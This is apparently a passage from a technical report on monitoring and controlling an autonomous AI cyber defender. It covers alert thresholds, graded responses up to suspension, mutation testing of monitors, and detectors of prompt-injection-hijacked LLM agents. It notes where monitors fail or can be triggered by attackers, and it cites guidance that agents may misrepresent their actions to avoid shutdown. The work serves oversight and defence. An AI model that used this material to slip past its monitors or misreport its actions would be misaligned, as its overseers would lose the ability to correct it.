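In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) used a program to build finite-state machines, or automata, from recorded runs. The runs came from twelve public datasets of agents that wrote code, browsed websites, operated desktop computers or served customers.

The program labels each message in a run with an activity, such as "search" or "edit". It creates a starting state and one state for each activity, then draws an arrow from one state to another whenever the second activity directly followed the first. It deletes any arrow whose transition occurred only once, unless that arrow was the only way out of a state. The resulting models were small, with 7 to 43 states. Replaying a run took at most 0.015 milliseconds, fast enough to check every action of a live defender.

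Because each state represents only the latest activity, the automaton is nearly the same as the Markov chain described earlier. The two predicted the next activity with almost equal accuracy on all twelve datasets. The main difference is that a plain automaton treats every remaining arrow as equally normal.

The paper also gives a formula for how many independent runs are enough to observe every transition:

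N = (1/p) × ln(r/δ)

where r is the number of transitions, p is the share of runs that contain the rarest one, and δ is the acceptable chance of missing any. For the coding agent SWE-agent, with 51 transitions, p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, N is about 693. If a cyber defender had as many transitions but used its rarest emergency response in only one episode in 1,000, it would need about 6,930 episodes. Rare but legitimate responses therefore determine how long the recording has to last.

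On the datasets tested, the automata rejected every random sequence and at least 99.9% of real sequences whose steps had been shuffled. They were worse at detecting missing steps, and accepted 39% of sequences with one deleted step in customer-service runs for a telecoms company. Similarly, if an approved defender sometimes went straight from Monitor to Restore, an automaton would accept that jump even when the situation called for an Analyse step in between.

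A change of language model could also be hard to detect. On three sets of customer-service tasks, Cho and colleagues built an automaton from one model's runs and replayed another model's runs through it. The automaton accepted between 96% and 99% of the steps on average. They conclude that an agent's tools and tasks shape its possible paths more than the model does. The models differed mainly in how often they took each path, so a monitor for policy drift would need the probability of each transition as well as the transitions themselves.

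### Unusual order and task failure

Runs made up of familiar steps can still fail, and the share of a run that the automaton accepted predicted failure no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.50. Classifiers trained on runs labelled as successes or failures did better. This table compares these classifiers by the information they used on two sets of coding tasks, alongside one unusual-sequence score.

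| Information | AUROC, SWE-agent | AUROC, SWE-smith |
|---|---|---|
| How often each activity occurred | 0.694 | 0.708 |
| How often each activity followed each other one | 0.698 | 0.708 |
| Score from a Markov chain | 0.452 | 0.719 |
| Length, variety and repetition of activities | 0.782 | 0.690 |
| Visits, message lengths and errors in each state | 0.813 | 0.718 |

Knowing which activity followed which was hardly more useful than counting the activities. On SWE-agent, the Markov score was worse than guessing. Failing a coding task is different from policy drift, and order may matter more when one intervention changes the effect of the next. Even so, the result is a good reason to compare any sequence model with simple counts in matched situations before accepting the extra complexity.

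Repetition was associated with failure on some tasks and success on others. Failed SWE-agent runs averaged 54.8 loops, compared with 25.3 in successful ones. On WebArena's web-browsing tasks, however, successful runs had more loops than failed ones (9.9 compared with 6.4). Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, likewise note that a long search through a code base may be a legitimate way to gather context. A defender that repeatedly analyses the same server could be stuck or could be following an attacker who keeps returning.

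### A high F1 score from a weak monitor

Cho and colleagues also simulated a runtime monitor that stops a run when it breaks simple limits, such as how much it repeats itself or how few different states it visits. On SWE-agent, the monitor intervened after an average of 32% of the run, with a precision of 85.9%, a recall of 95.5% and an F1 of 0.904. However, 84.3% of the test runs failed, so flagging every run would have given a higher F1 of 0.914.

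The paper does not define lift where it reports the monitor's results, but elsewhere it uses the term for a failure rate divided by the overall failure rate. The SWE-agent figures fit that definition (85.9% / 84.3% = 1.02), so a flagged run was only 2% more likely to fail than a run picked at random. The next table includes the share of successful runs that were flagged, calculated from the published precision, recall and lift.

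| Task | F1 | Lift | Failed runs flagged | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 0.904 | 1.02 | 95.5% | About 84% |
| Airline customer service | 0.776 | 1.27 | 79.2% | About 37% |
| Retail customer service | 0.409 | 0.95 | 60.0% | About 65% |
| SWE-smith | 0.276 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |

The airline monitor had a lower F1 than the SWE-agent monitor but was clearly better at distinguishing successful runs from failed ones. The retail monitor flagged successful runs slightly more often than failed ones. OIL-AD's weakest result, an F1 of 0.396 for ships on detours, also looks better by this measure. In that test, 9.1% of the trajectories were abnormal and 28.7% of OIL-AD's alerts were correct, a lift of about 3.2.

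F1 can mislead in this way because it doesn't count the healthy runs that the monitor correctly leaves unflagged. The great majority of a cyber defender's runs should be healthy, so a monitor that flagged 84% of them would be useless, however many faults it caught.

A stricter limit on repetition removed the false alarms on SWE-agent but caught only 11.3% of the failures. The paper's counts imply that the test set had 337 failed runs and 63 successful ones, so the strict monitor caught about 38 failures. With only 63 successful runs, the true false alarm rate could still be nearly 5%. That is high for resetting the agent automatically, as Cho and colleagues suggest, because a reset could interrupt a cyber defender while it is containing an attack.

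## Setting alert thresholds and what each alert triggers

Whether a false alarm rate is too high depends on what an alert triggers and how many alerts staff can examine. Suppose a security team has two hours a day to check the defender's alerts, and each alert takes an hour. If the monitor scores 2,000 windows of activity a day, flagging 0.1% of normal windows would produce about two false alerts a day, which is all the team can check. A rate of 1%, which sounds strict, would produce about 20. The costs, rates and staffing levels in this section's examples are invented, except where the text names a source.

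### Why most alerts are false

Abnormal behaviour should be rare in a defender its owners have approved. Suppose one window in 10,000 is abnormal, and the monitor flags 95% of abnormal windows and 1% of normal ones.

| Type of window | Number a day | Flagged a day |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 0.2 | 0.19 |
| Normal | 1,999.8 | 20.0 |

Staff would get about 20 false alerts a day and one true alert every five days, so under 1% of alerts would be true. In general,

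share of alerts that are true = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the share of windows that are abnormal, d is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate. Half the alerts would be true if f fell to about 0.0095%, or one false alert every five days. Better detection hardly helps. A monitor that caught every abnormal window but still flagged 1% of normal ones would raise the share only from 0.94% to 0.99%.

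*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) warns against judging an alert by the detector's accuracy while ignoring how rare intrusions are. Its example is a small site with a million audit records and two intrusions a day, each intrusion affecting ten records. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, it would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be true. At 100 false alarms a day, only about 2% of alarms would be true.

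Axelsson believed that security officers would soon learn to ignore all alarms if too few were true, even if they had time to check each one. He did not measure this or say what share of true alarms an officer would need. If he is right, the owners need to set a minimum share of true alerts as well as an alert budget. In the first example, a team that received two false alerts a day would stay close to its budget, but only about one alert in twelve would be true.

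He also expected the problem to grow, because faster computers produce more records without a proportional increase in intrusions. Similarly, a defender that makes decisions more often produces more normal windows that its monitor can flag by mistake.

The absence of an alert in a single window is weak evidence that the window is normal. In the example, any window has a 99.99% probability of being normal, and the absence of an alert raises that only to 99.9995%.

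### Converting a published rate into alerts per day

Researchers report false alarms per step, per episode or per run, so owners have to convert these rates into alerts per day. The out-of-distribution monitor that Samaddar and colleagues tested in CAGE 2 flagged 1.5% of 100-step episodes against the Meander attacker when nothing had changed. A defender that makes one decision a minute completes 14.4 episodes of that length a day. If each flagged episode produces one alert, the monitor will raise 14.4 × 0.015 = 0.216 false alerts a day, or one every four to five days.

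That rate would fit the team's budget easily, but it depends on the defender's speed and on the attacker. At one decision a second, the same monitor would raise about 13 false alerts a day. At the 0.1% rate measured against B-line, a defender making one decision a minute would cause a false alert only about every ten weeks.

The estimate is also uncertain because it comes from only 15 flagged episodes in 1,000. The true rate could plausibly be between 0.8% and 2.5%, or one false alert every three to eight days. A bigger concern is that the rate may not carry over to a live network, because every test episode included an active attacker. A quiet network might produce fewer rare situations, but staff installing software and changing settings would probably produce more.

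### Several monitors and repeated flags

The earlier sections describe five monitors, which cover inputs, choices, outcomes, rules and sequences. If each raises a false alert every ten days on average, staff will get one every two days. The simplest remedy is to set an acceptable total rate of false alerts and divide it among the monitors. A monitor that runs a separate test for each of 13 machines has to divide its share among those tests.

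Owners could instead require two monitors to agree before responding. If each of the five monitors independently flags 1% of normal windows, at least one flags 4.9% of them, or 98 a day, but two or more flag the same window only about twice a day. Kang and colleagues suggest a similar safeguard for the defender itself, in which it would need two independent signs of ransomware before containing a server. But requiring agreement would miss faults that only one monitor detects. For example, if Remove stops working against a new exploit, only the outcome monitor may react. It is therefore better to use agreement to strengthen a response than to require it for every response.

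Another option is to wait for the same monitor to flag again. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the dilemma that acting on every signal is costly when intruders are rare, while ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes policies that specify how long to wait before responding. A simple version alerts after k flagged windows in a row. If each window has a probability q of a flag, independently of the others, the average number of windows until the alert is

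(1 − qᵏ) / ((1 − q) × qᵏ)

The table applies this to 2,000 windows a day with a 1% false positive rate. A strong monitor flags 95% of windows during a fault, and a weak one flags 30%.

| Flags in a row | Average time between false alerts | Average delay, strong monitor | Average delay, weak monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 minutes | 45 seconds | 2.4 minutes |
| 2 | 5 days | 1.6 minutes | 10 minutes |
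| 3 | 505 days | 2.4 minutes | 37 minutes |

Waiting for a second flag prevents fewer false alerts when false flags tend to repeat. They are rarely independent, because neighbouring windows share most of the same network state. Suppose that 1% of normal windows still get a flag, but each false flag has a 50% chance of leading to another in the next window. Runs of two or more false flags would then occur five times a day, compared with once in five days if the flags were independent, and runs of three or more would occur two or three times a day. Owners should therefore measure how often flags repeat on fault-free data before they rely on repetition.

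The delay matters little for policy drift that develops over weeks, and methods such as CUSUM are well suited to detecting it. But a faulty defender could isolate the four hundred laptops from the earlier example within ten minutes, so the first violation of a rule about bursts or combined effect should trigger an alert.

### When an alert justifies acting

Staff rarely know for certain that an alert is true, so they have to weigh two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability of a fault, C_false the cost of acting when there is no fault, and C_miss the extra cost of not acting when there is one. Acting without need costs (1 − p) × C_false on average, and failing to act costs p × C_miss. Acting is therefore the cheaper choice when

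p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Suppose a missed fault leads to 200 hours of staff work and lost service. A one-hour review is worthwhile when the probability of a fault, p, is above 1/201, or about 0.5%. Suspending the defender wastes 50 hours if nothing is wrong, so it is worthwhile only when p is above 50/250, or 20%.

These thresholds depend on rough estimates. If a missed fault wasted only 100 hours, the suspension threshold would rise to 33%, and if it wasted 400 hours, the threshold would fall to 11%. Even so, the review and suspension thresholds would remain far apart. The table compares both thresholds with the probability of a fault after different kinds of evidence, using the monitor from the base-rate example.

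| Evidence | Probability of a fault | Review? | Suspend? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information from the monitor | 0.01% | No | No |
| One flag | 0.9% | Yes | No |
| Two flags in a row, independent if nothing is wrong | 47% | Yes | Yes |
| Two flags in a row, where half of false flags repeat | 1.8% | Yes | No |
| One flag just after an update that makes one window in 100 abnormal | 49% | Yes | Yes |

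The same flag can justify a stronger response when a fault is more likely. For example, owners could respond more strongly for a few days after an update to the policy, its prompts or the way it processes observations.

The cost rule can conflict with the alert budget. It supports a one-hour review of each of the 20 daily flags, since each review saves an average of 0.94% × 200 = 1.9 hours. But these reviews would take 20 hours a day, and the team has only two to spare. The calculation supports hiring more reviewers. Until they arrive, the team should review the alerts most likely to indicate a fault, or those where a mistake would do the most harm, and only record the rest.

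### Five levels of response

The owners can choose responses that fall between ignoring a flag and suspending the defender. Each threshold in this table comes from the cost rule, with a missed fault counted as 200 hours.

| Level | What happens | Cost if nothing is wrong | Worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | The monitor saves the flag and its context for later analysis | Almost none | Any probability |
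| Review | A person examines the case while the defender carries on | 1 hour | 0.5% |
| Restrict | The defender may take only reversible actions | 5 hours | 2.4% |
| Hand over | The defender proposes actions and a person decides | 20 hours | 9.1% |
| Suspend | The defender takes no action | 50 hours | 20% |

The thresholds compare each response with doing nothing and assume that the response prevents the whole loss. When a milder response is available, suspension needs stronger evidence. Suppose restriction prevents 150 of the 200 hours of loss. Compared with restriction, suspension saves 50 more hours if there is a fault and loses 45 more if there is none. Suspension is therefore better only when the probability of a fault is above 45/95, or about 47%, which is more than twice the threshold in the table.

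Restriction works only if the owners define "reversible" carefully. Staff can release an isolated laptop in a moment, but restoring a machine may erase files that exist nowhere else. Reversible actions can also do serious harm in large numbers. The defender that isolates four hundred laptops would comply with the restriction, so the restricted level also needs a limit on how many machines it may affect at once.

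The monitor could apply the restriction automatically, because it causes little disruption and staff can lift it quickly. Joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate recommends automatically limiting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. A suspension is more disruptive, so a person should usually decide whether to impose one. Kang and colleagues also describe conditions for withdrawing authority that don't require estimating a probability, including repeated false positives on the same type of critical machine and a failed rehearsal of the rollback procedure. After a failed rehearsal, the defender may not act again until the procedure passes a new test.

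A handover works only if someone is available to take control. Samaddar and colleagues intend their monitor to pass unfamiliar situations to experts, although their experiments used an automatic Restore instead. Kang and colleagues propose measuring how long staff take to acknowledge an override request and requiring 95% of responses to arrive within a set limit. If the on-call engineer needs 40 minutes to log in at night, a handover amounts to a 40-minute suspension. The owners might therefore restrict the defender at night in cases where they would hand over control during the day.

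The defender must not be able to lift its own restrictions. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid a shutdown or constraint, and advises against letting agents change their own privileges. Owners should therefore enforce each level through the defender's accounts and network permissions, not just through an instruction in its prompt. Under the interim NCSC advice that DIGIT describes, an agent would have no network access by default and would be permitted only the connections it needs. This would also make a restriction easier to apply, because staff could shorten the list of permitted connections.

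Kang and colleagues require at least two independent channels for a full halt, in case one fails. The halt must also reduce the defender's authority without opening new routes for an attacker. Stopping the defender's program but leaving its administrator account active would not meet that requirement.

The Australian government's guidance *Opportunities for AI in Cyber Defence* describes verifying the integrity and expected behaviour of a model and its data before restoring the model's autonomy. Replaying saved observations is one way to check the behaviour. A person should then approve the return to normal operation, because a timer could give control back to a policy that is still faulty.

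### The exposure left by a suspended defender

A self-driving car that meets conditions it cannot handle can pull over and stop. The industry standard SAE J3016 calls the result a minimal risk condition, a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) points out that this condition isn't a safe state if its remaining risk is above the accepted threshold. By analogy, suspending a cyber defender is safe only if the network can tolerate the attacks that might occur while it is suspended.

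The 50 hours lost to suspension in the example could consist of 30 hours that staff spend covering the defender's work and an expected loss of 20 hours from responding to attacks by hand. The suspension lasts two days, and an attack that needs a fast response occurs about once every ten days, so the owners should expect 0.2 such attacks. If responding by hand loses 100 more hours per attack, 0.2 attacks account for the 20 hours.

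If an attack is already under way, the loss from suspending the defender rises to about 150 hours, and the threshold rises from 20% to 43%. But an unfamiliar attack is likely to trigger the monitor for unusual inputs. In tests by Samaddar and colleagues, an unknown attacker produced many more flags per episode than a known one. A rule that suspended the defender after several such flags would switch it off during a new kind of attack, and an attacker who discovered the rule could trigger it deliberately. Flags about unfamiliar inputs should therefore lead to a review or a restriction unless there is separate evidence that the defender's choices are wrong.

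The owners also have to decide what happens to unfinished work. A suspended defender may leave twelve machines isolated, two Restores half complete and several decoys running. Releasing every machine automatically could let an attacker back onto the network, but leaving them all isolated could keep a service offline. The monitor should list every current intervention for staff, with its time and reason.

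A fallback can reduce the exposure. If the policy has changed, an earlier approved version may be able to replace it. *Opportunities for AI in Cyber Defence* lists rolling back a model as a recovery step when staff suspect compromise or unintended drift, and recommends testing how cyber defence would continue if an AI tool failed. If the approved policy is failing because the network has changed, a rollback would not help. Simple rules could provide some protection, although the rule-based defender in *Beyond CAGE* performed far worse than the trained ones. For a burst of failed logins during a clock fault, Kang and colleagues propose milder measures than revoking credentials, such as slowing down login attempts or asking for extra proof of identity.

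### Reading the monitors together

The right response also depends on the cause, which a single monitor often can't identify. This table is inferred from what each monitor compares. The live choices column refers to choices in matched situations.

| Inputs | Replay | Live choices | Outcomes | Likely cause | First step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | Unchanged | Unchanged | Steady or worse | Changed inputs | Look for a new attacker or a change to the network, and keep the policy |
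| Familiar | Changed | Changed | Steady or worse | Changed policy, blending weight or instructions | Restrict the defender and compare versions |
| Unfamiliar | Changed | Changed | Steady or worse | Changed inputs and a changed policy | Restrict the defender, then investigate both |
| Familiar | Unchanged | Changed | Steady or worse | A policy change that the replay set doesn't cover, or situations grouped too broadly | Give the recent cases to the approved policy |
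| Familiar | Unchanged | Unchanged | Worse | An intervention that no longer works | Measure how often each action succeeds |
| Nearly all unfamiliar, from one moment | Unchanged | Apparently changed everywhere | Steady | Faulty monitor or log | Give the monitor saved records that it used to accept |

The vulnerability scanner that probed the factory's servers every night would produce the pattern in the top row. The input monitor would flag the scans, while replay would show that the policy still made its approved choices.

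Replay can mislead if the copy of the policy differs from the live defender. For example, if a faulty script has altered the live blending weight but not the copy's, replay will show no change even though the live defender's choices have changed. Staff should check that the versions and settings match before ruling out a changed policy.

Monitors that rely on the same log can fail together. If an update renames the field that identifies a machine's type, the monitors for inputs, choices and sequences may all raise alerts within a minute. These alerts would share one cause, so staff who counted them as three separate pieces of evidence would overestimate the case against the defender. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends several independent monitoring systems that cross-check agents' reports and system logs. For the systems to be independent in practice, at least one should get its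 data from another source, such as the network equipment that isolates a machine.

If a monitor normally raises an alert only once every few weeks, staff may take a long time to notice that it has stopped working. To catch this sooner, they could insert a clearly marked abnormal record every day and check that the monitor flags it. The marking lets them exclude these tests from the alert count and the baseline.

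### Official guidance and a practitioner's threshold

Official guidance favours human control but provides no alert thresholds. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance allows organisations to use behavioural baselines to trigger alerts or pauses, and recommends continuous evaluation to decide when to reduce an agent's autonomy. It also advises organisations to make uncertain agents stop and ask a person, and to design agents to keep part of their function when something fails. These last two recommendations are harder to reconcile for a cyber defender than for most office software, because a defender that stops leaves the network exposed. Restricting the defender to reversible actions is a reasonable compromise.

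*Opportunities for AI in Cyber Defence* would limit autonomous actions to those that are narrow, approved in advance and reversible. It also recommends human approval of "high impact or state-changing actions". This phrase probably refers to changes with serious consequences. Read literally, it would cover every intervention, since even isolating a laptop changes its state, and the defender could not take even reversible interventions alone. The guidance also lists oversight fatigue as a risk, so sending every small action to a person for approval could weaken human oversight.

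There is wide agreement that people must be able to stop the system. *Autonomous Cyber Defense*, a report from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, says that operators need to be able to redirect or terminate it, and need enough data to supervise it. In August 2026, the NCSC urged organisations to retain the ability to shut agents down immediately, according to MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026). The agency issued this advice after several incidents in which AI models took unintended or unsanctioned actions, and formal guidance will replace it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. None of this advice specifies how much evidence should lead owners to shut a system down.

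Security practitioners have proposed a more specific trigger, reconsidering an agent's autonomy when people have undone two of its actions in a quarter. The rule is simple to apply, but its effect depends heavily on how often the defender acts. The next table assumes that 1% of interventions are mistakes, the lower end of Sasha Slankamenac's suggested tolerance, and that staff reverse every mistake. The adjusted limits would trigger in about 2% of quarters if the error rate stayed at 1%.

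| Interventions a quarter | Chance of two or more reversals at a 1% error rate | Adjusted limit | Chance of reaching the adjusted limit if errors triple to 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.7% | 2 | 12% |
| 200 | 60% | 6 | 56% |
| 2,000 | Nearly 100% | 30 | Nearly 100% |

A limit of two therefore suits a defender that acts about 20 times a quarter. For one that acts 2,000 times, it would trigger an alert practically every quarter, and staff would learn to ignore it. But the last column shows that at 20 interventions a quarter, even a tripled error rate would usually not trigger an alert, so owners of a defender that seldom acts need planted attacks or replay to detect a decline.

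The proposal also gives each grant of autonomy an expiry date. If nobody renews the grant, a person has to approve every action. Unlike the limit on reversals, the expiry takes effect even if nobody has noticed a mistake. A forgotten expiry can slow the network's defence, so owners should set the date for a working day with enough staff to approve the defender's actions.

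## Testing the monitor

Before owners rely on a monitor's alerts, they need to know how often it raises false alarms and which faults it misses. They can find out in a simulator or on a practice network by running the approved defender unchanged and then introducing known faults one at a time. This is similar to mutation testing, in which software engineers add deliberate bugs to a program to see whether its tests catch them.

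In *μPRL*, Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) apply mutation testing to reinforcement learning. They collected real mistakes from developers' posts and code repositories, derived 15 kinds of fault from them, and built eight into a tool. For each setting of a fault, they train ten normal agents and ten faulty ones, in pairs that share a random seed. A set of test situations catches the fault if the faulty agent does significantly worse in at least half the pairs, excluding those where it does better. They discard faults that make no detectable difference even in the training situations, as well as trivial ones, where the faulty agent fails in over 90% of the situations that the normal agent handles.

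We infer that this method could also be used to test a monitor, with one important change. Thomas and colleagues look for worse performance, but a monitor for policy drift should detect an unapproved change even if the defender's score stays the same or improves. Owners should therefore use replay to check whether a fault has changed the defender's choices, and keep the fault in the test if it has.

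### The procedure

1. Fix the monitor's thresholds and the number of runs. Nobody may adjust them after seeing the results.
2. Run the approved defender unchanged, with quiet periods, the attackers in the baseline, and harmless events such as backups and software updates. Every alert in these runs is a false alarm.
3. Save the state of the simulator. Continue from it twice, once with a single change and once without.
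4. Record which monitors alert, how many decisions the defender makes before the first alert, and how much harm it does by then.
5. Repeat with other random seeds and with larger and smaller versions of the change. Then undo it and test the next one.

The last column of this table is inferred from what each monitor compares.

| Change | How to create it | What should react |
|---|---|---|
| Altered weights | Add random noise to the neural network's weights | Replay |
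| Different Restore penalty | Retrain with a penalty of 0.5 or 0.1 per Restore instead of 1 | Replay and live choices |
| New attacker | Use an attacker that is missing from the baseline | Inputs, while replay stays unchanged |
| New subnet | Connect machines that are missing from the baseline | Inputs, or a list of connected machines |
| Missing logs | Delete or delay the records from one subnet | A check that records are complete |
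| Repeated-intervention fault | Make the software carry out each Restore three times | The rule on repetition, while replay stays unchanged |

Owners should also retrain the defender with the original penalty as a control and compare the two sets of alerts. Two training runs with the same settings can produce different strategies, so an alert on the policy trained with the new penalty might be caused by the retraining alone. The comparison shows whether the monitor detects the defender's greater willingness to restore machines.

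Several new attackers for CAGE 2 already exist. One, which *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2026) calls RedSwitch, is the attacker described earlier that switches from Meander to B-line. A tester can get the exact step of the switch from the simulator and so measure the detection delay precisely. King and colleagues created two more, Sleepy-Meander and Sleepy-B-Line. Mujtaba and colleagues built attackers that target the servers that matter for confidentiality, integrity or availability.

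A new subnet is harder to test in isolation. Mujtaba and colleagues built a network generator that enlarges the three existing subnets, and they trained a separate defender for each network size. An owner who did the same would change the policy and the network together. If the defender's inputs have a fixed size, it's more informative to leave the policy unchanged and connect machines that the defender cannot observe. IT staff could easily do this by accident on a live network.

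Testing one change at a time shows which fault caused an alert, but some faults appear only under different conditions. *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults* (2023) found that testing agents in modified environments exposed faults that the training environment had hidden. It also notes that combined faults can be harder to detect. After testing single changes, owners could test a few pairs, such as a retrained policy with missing logs.

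### Share detected, delay and harm

Owners should report the detection rate for each change separately, because an average can hide a fault that the monitor always misses. They also need to compare each rate with the alert rate in unchanged runs. If the monitor alerts in 10% of faulty runs and in 9% of unchanged runs of the same length, it has hardly detected the fault. A monitor can have this problem despite a good summary score. The one that Cho and colleagues tested had an F1 of 0.904 but a lift of only 1.02.

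Average delay can be misleadingly short if it leaves out the faults that the monitor missed. Suppose a tester follows ten faulty runs for 100 steps each. The monitor alerts after 10 steps in six of them and never alerts in the other four. The average delay is 10 steps if the tester counts only the runs with alerts, but 46 steps if the tester counts each miss as 100 steps. *ReAP* (2026), which presents a monitor for robots, counts missed failures the second way.

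Even a short delay may be too long. The rolling factory shutdown described earlier takes only four steps, so an alert at the second step could save two of the four machines, but an alert at the fifth would save none, although both would count as quick detections. Comparing the paired runs measures the harm directly. If the faulty run loses 90 service minutes before the alert and the fault-free run loses 20 over the same period, the fault caused 70 minutes of lost service.

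*RESCUE* (2026) applies this kind of comparison to monitors for robots. It restores a saved state and estimates whether stopping the robot at the alarm would have been worthwhile. One monitor had a false alarm rate of 2.3%, yet acting on its alarms was still worse overall than ignoring them. Another was good at ranking failures above successes, but its threshold was meant to give a false alarm rate of 5% and gave 26.5% in the test.

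The harm can also vary widely between runs. In *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* (2025), a CAGE 2 defender trained only against B-line lost an average of 20.8 points against Meander, with a reported spread of 14.5. If that spread is a standard deviation, an average over 20 runs would still be uncertain by about 6 points either way.

### How many runs a false-alarm claim needs

A test with no false alarms does not show that the monitor never raises one. If the true rate is p per episode, the chance of no false alarm in n independent episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

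(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%

Three hundred episodes without a false alarm are therefore still consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as about 1%. The 3/n rule used earlier for baselines gives the same answer. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, applies the rule to side effects that nobody observed in a trial, and also recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* points out that other confidence levels require a more general formula. At 99% confidence, the limit for 300 episodes is about 1.5%.

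| False alarms in 300 episodes | Observed rate | Upper limit at 95% confidence | Episodes needed to show a rate below 1% with that many alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% | About 300 |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% | About 475 |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% | About 775 |

If a defender makes one decision a minute, a false alert in 1% of 100-step episodes means about one false alert a week. To show that false alerts occur less than once a month, the owner would need about 90 days' worth of episodes without one. A simulator can produce these episodes quickly, but the result would apply only to the simulated conditions.

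The same caution applies to detection. If a monitor catches all of 20 independent examples of a fault, its true detection rate could still be as low as 86%. Episodes from the same retrained policy don't count as independent examples of retraining. Mujtaba and colleagues trained five defenders for each experiment and ran each for many episodes. A test with five retrained policies and 100 episodes each would produce 500 episodes but only five examples of what retraining can produce. If the monitor caught all five, it might still miss up to 45% of other policies retrained in the same way.

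Overlapping windows inflate the sample size even more. A 100-step episode contains 81 windows of 20 steps, so 300 episodes contain 24,300 windows. These windows are not independent, because neighbouring windows share 19 of their 20 steps and one odd step appears in up to 20 windows. Treating them as independent would put the false positive rate below 3/24,300, or about 0.012% of windows. If 1% of episodes contained a false alarm that lasted for 20 windows, the monitor would wrongly flag about 0.25% of windows, 20 times that limit. Even windows that don't overlap are not independent if they come from the same episode, because they come from the same attack.

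The safest unit to count is therefore the whole episode or, on a live network, the whole incident. Repeating an episode with the same random seed adds no evidence if it reproduces the same events. *OGAM* (2026), another monitor for robots, falsely stopped 3–5% of successful runs in its tests, and the paper states that these observed rates do not establish a bound.

### Detectors of hijacked language-model agents

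The most thorough recent test of monitors for language-model agents concerns hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, first reviewed eleven earlier evaluations. In each evaluation, attacks or anomalies made up a fixed share of the test cases, ranging from 16% to 86%. Six of the eleven reported no test on data from a second source.

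They then tested detectors on two sets of recorded agent runs. The first, AgentDrift, has 12,536 artificial runs written by a Llama model, covering email, banking, web browsing, coding and medicine. An attack succeeds in 5,536 of them. The rest are ordinary runs, failed attacks, and 1,500 "hard negatives", which are harmless runs that are easy to mistake for attacks. The second set comes from AgentDojo, the benchmark that Kekatos and colleagues used to test rules. It contains real runs by five language models, 2,294 of them hijacked and 392 benign. Abbasi and colleagues separately scored another 4,987 runs in which the attack failed.

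All the detectors except AlignmentCheck learned from AgentDrift. AlignmentCheck, a monitor from Meta, uses a language model to check whether each action serves the user's request. The table shows what precision (the share of alerts that are correct) would be if 2% of runs were hijacked. The figure for step meaning is calculated from the published detection and false alarm rates.

| What the detector uses | AUROC on AgentDrift | Precision at a 2% attack rate | AUROC on a field whose tools were all new | AUROC on AgentDojo |
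|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten features, such as run length and variety of tools | 0.830 | 5.4% | 0.792–0.896 | 0.482 |
| Those features plus how often each tool occurs | 0.879 | 7.6% | 0.739–0.862 | 0.473 |
| Those features plus the order of tools | 0.936 | 23.8% | 0.639–0.736 | 0.513 |
| The meaning of each step, as a vector | 0.998 | Over 90% | 0.904–0.959 | 0.481 |
| All words in the run | 0.999 | At least 77% | 0.980–0.996 | 0.520 |
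| AlignmentCheck with a Llama model | 0.856 | 7.3% | 0.829–0.925 | 0.930 |

The second detector has a respectable AUROC of 0.879, but at a 2% attack rate it would raise about 12 false alerts for every true one. This is the base-rate problem again, and precision also depends on the kind of harmless run. The detector flagged 12% of ordinary runs and 39% of hard negatives, so at the same attack rate its precision would be 11.7% if all harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives. A cyber defender's owner could similarly overestimate a monitor's precision by testing it only when little is happening.

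**Unseen tools.** When the researchers hid the names of the tools, the detector that used their order fell from the best of the first three to the worst. Its AUROC dropped from 0.936 to 0.674, and its false positive rate rose from 4.5% to 74%. The ranking changed when roughly half the tools were still known. Performance fell because the detector represented every unknown tool by one special symbol that never occurred in training. Randomly replacing 20% of the tool names with that symbol during training kept the false positive rate between 5% and 7%, but the AUROC still fell to 0.794 when all the tools were unknown.

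None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on a second benchmark, AgentDojo. The same kinds of detector scored between 0.741 and 0.996 when the researchers trained them on other AgentDojo tasks, so AgentDojo itself was not too hard. The word-based detector had partly learned quirks of how the AgentDrift runs were made. For example, the token "2026" appeared in 74% of AgentDrift's ordinary training runs but only 5% of the hijacked ones.

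AlignmentCheck needed no training on either benchmark and did well on AgentDojo, though Meta had used AgentDojo to evaluate it, which may have helped. Its decisions would still include too many false alarms to be practical when attacks are rare. At a 2% attack rate, its precision on AgentDojo would be 9.6% with the Llama model and 32% with Claude Sonnet 5.5. On AgentDrift, its precision with Claude Sonnet 5.5 would be 5.4%.

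These results are limited because nearly all the hijacked AgentDojo runs came from a few models, including 81% from one version of GPT-4o. The reversal in rankings did not consistently recur when the researchers held out one part of AgentDojo at a time. They scored each run only after it had finished, so the study did not measure detection delay or harm.

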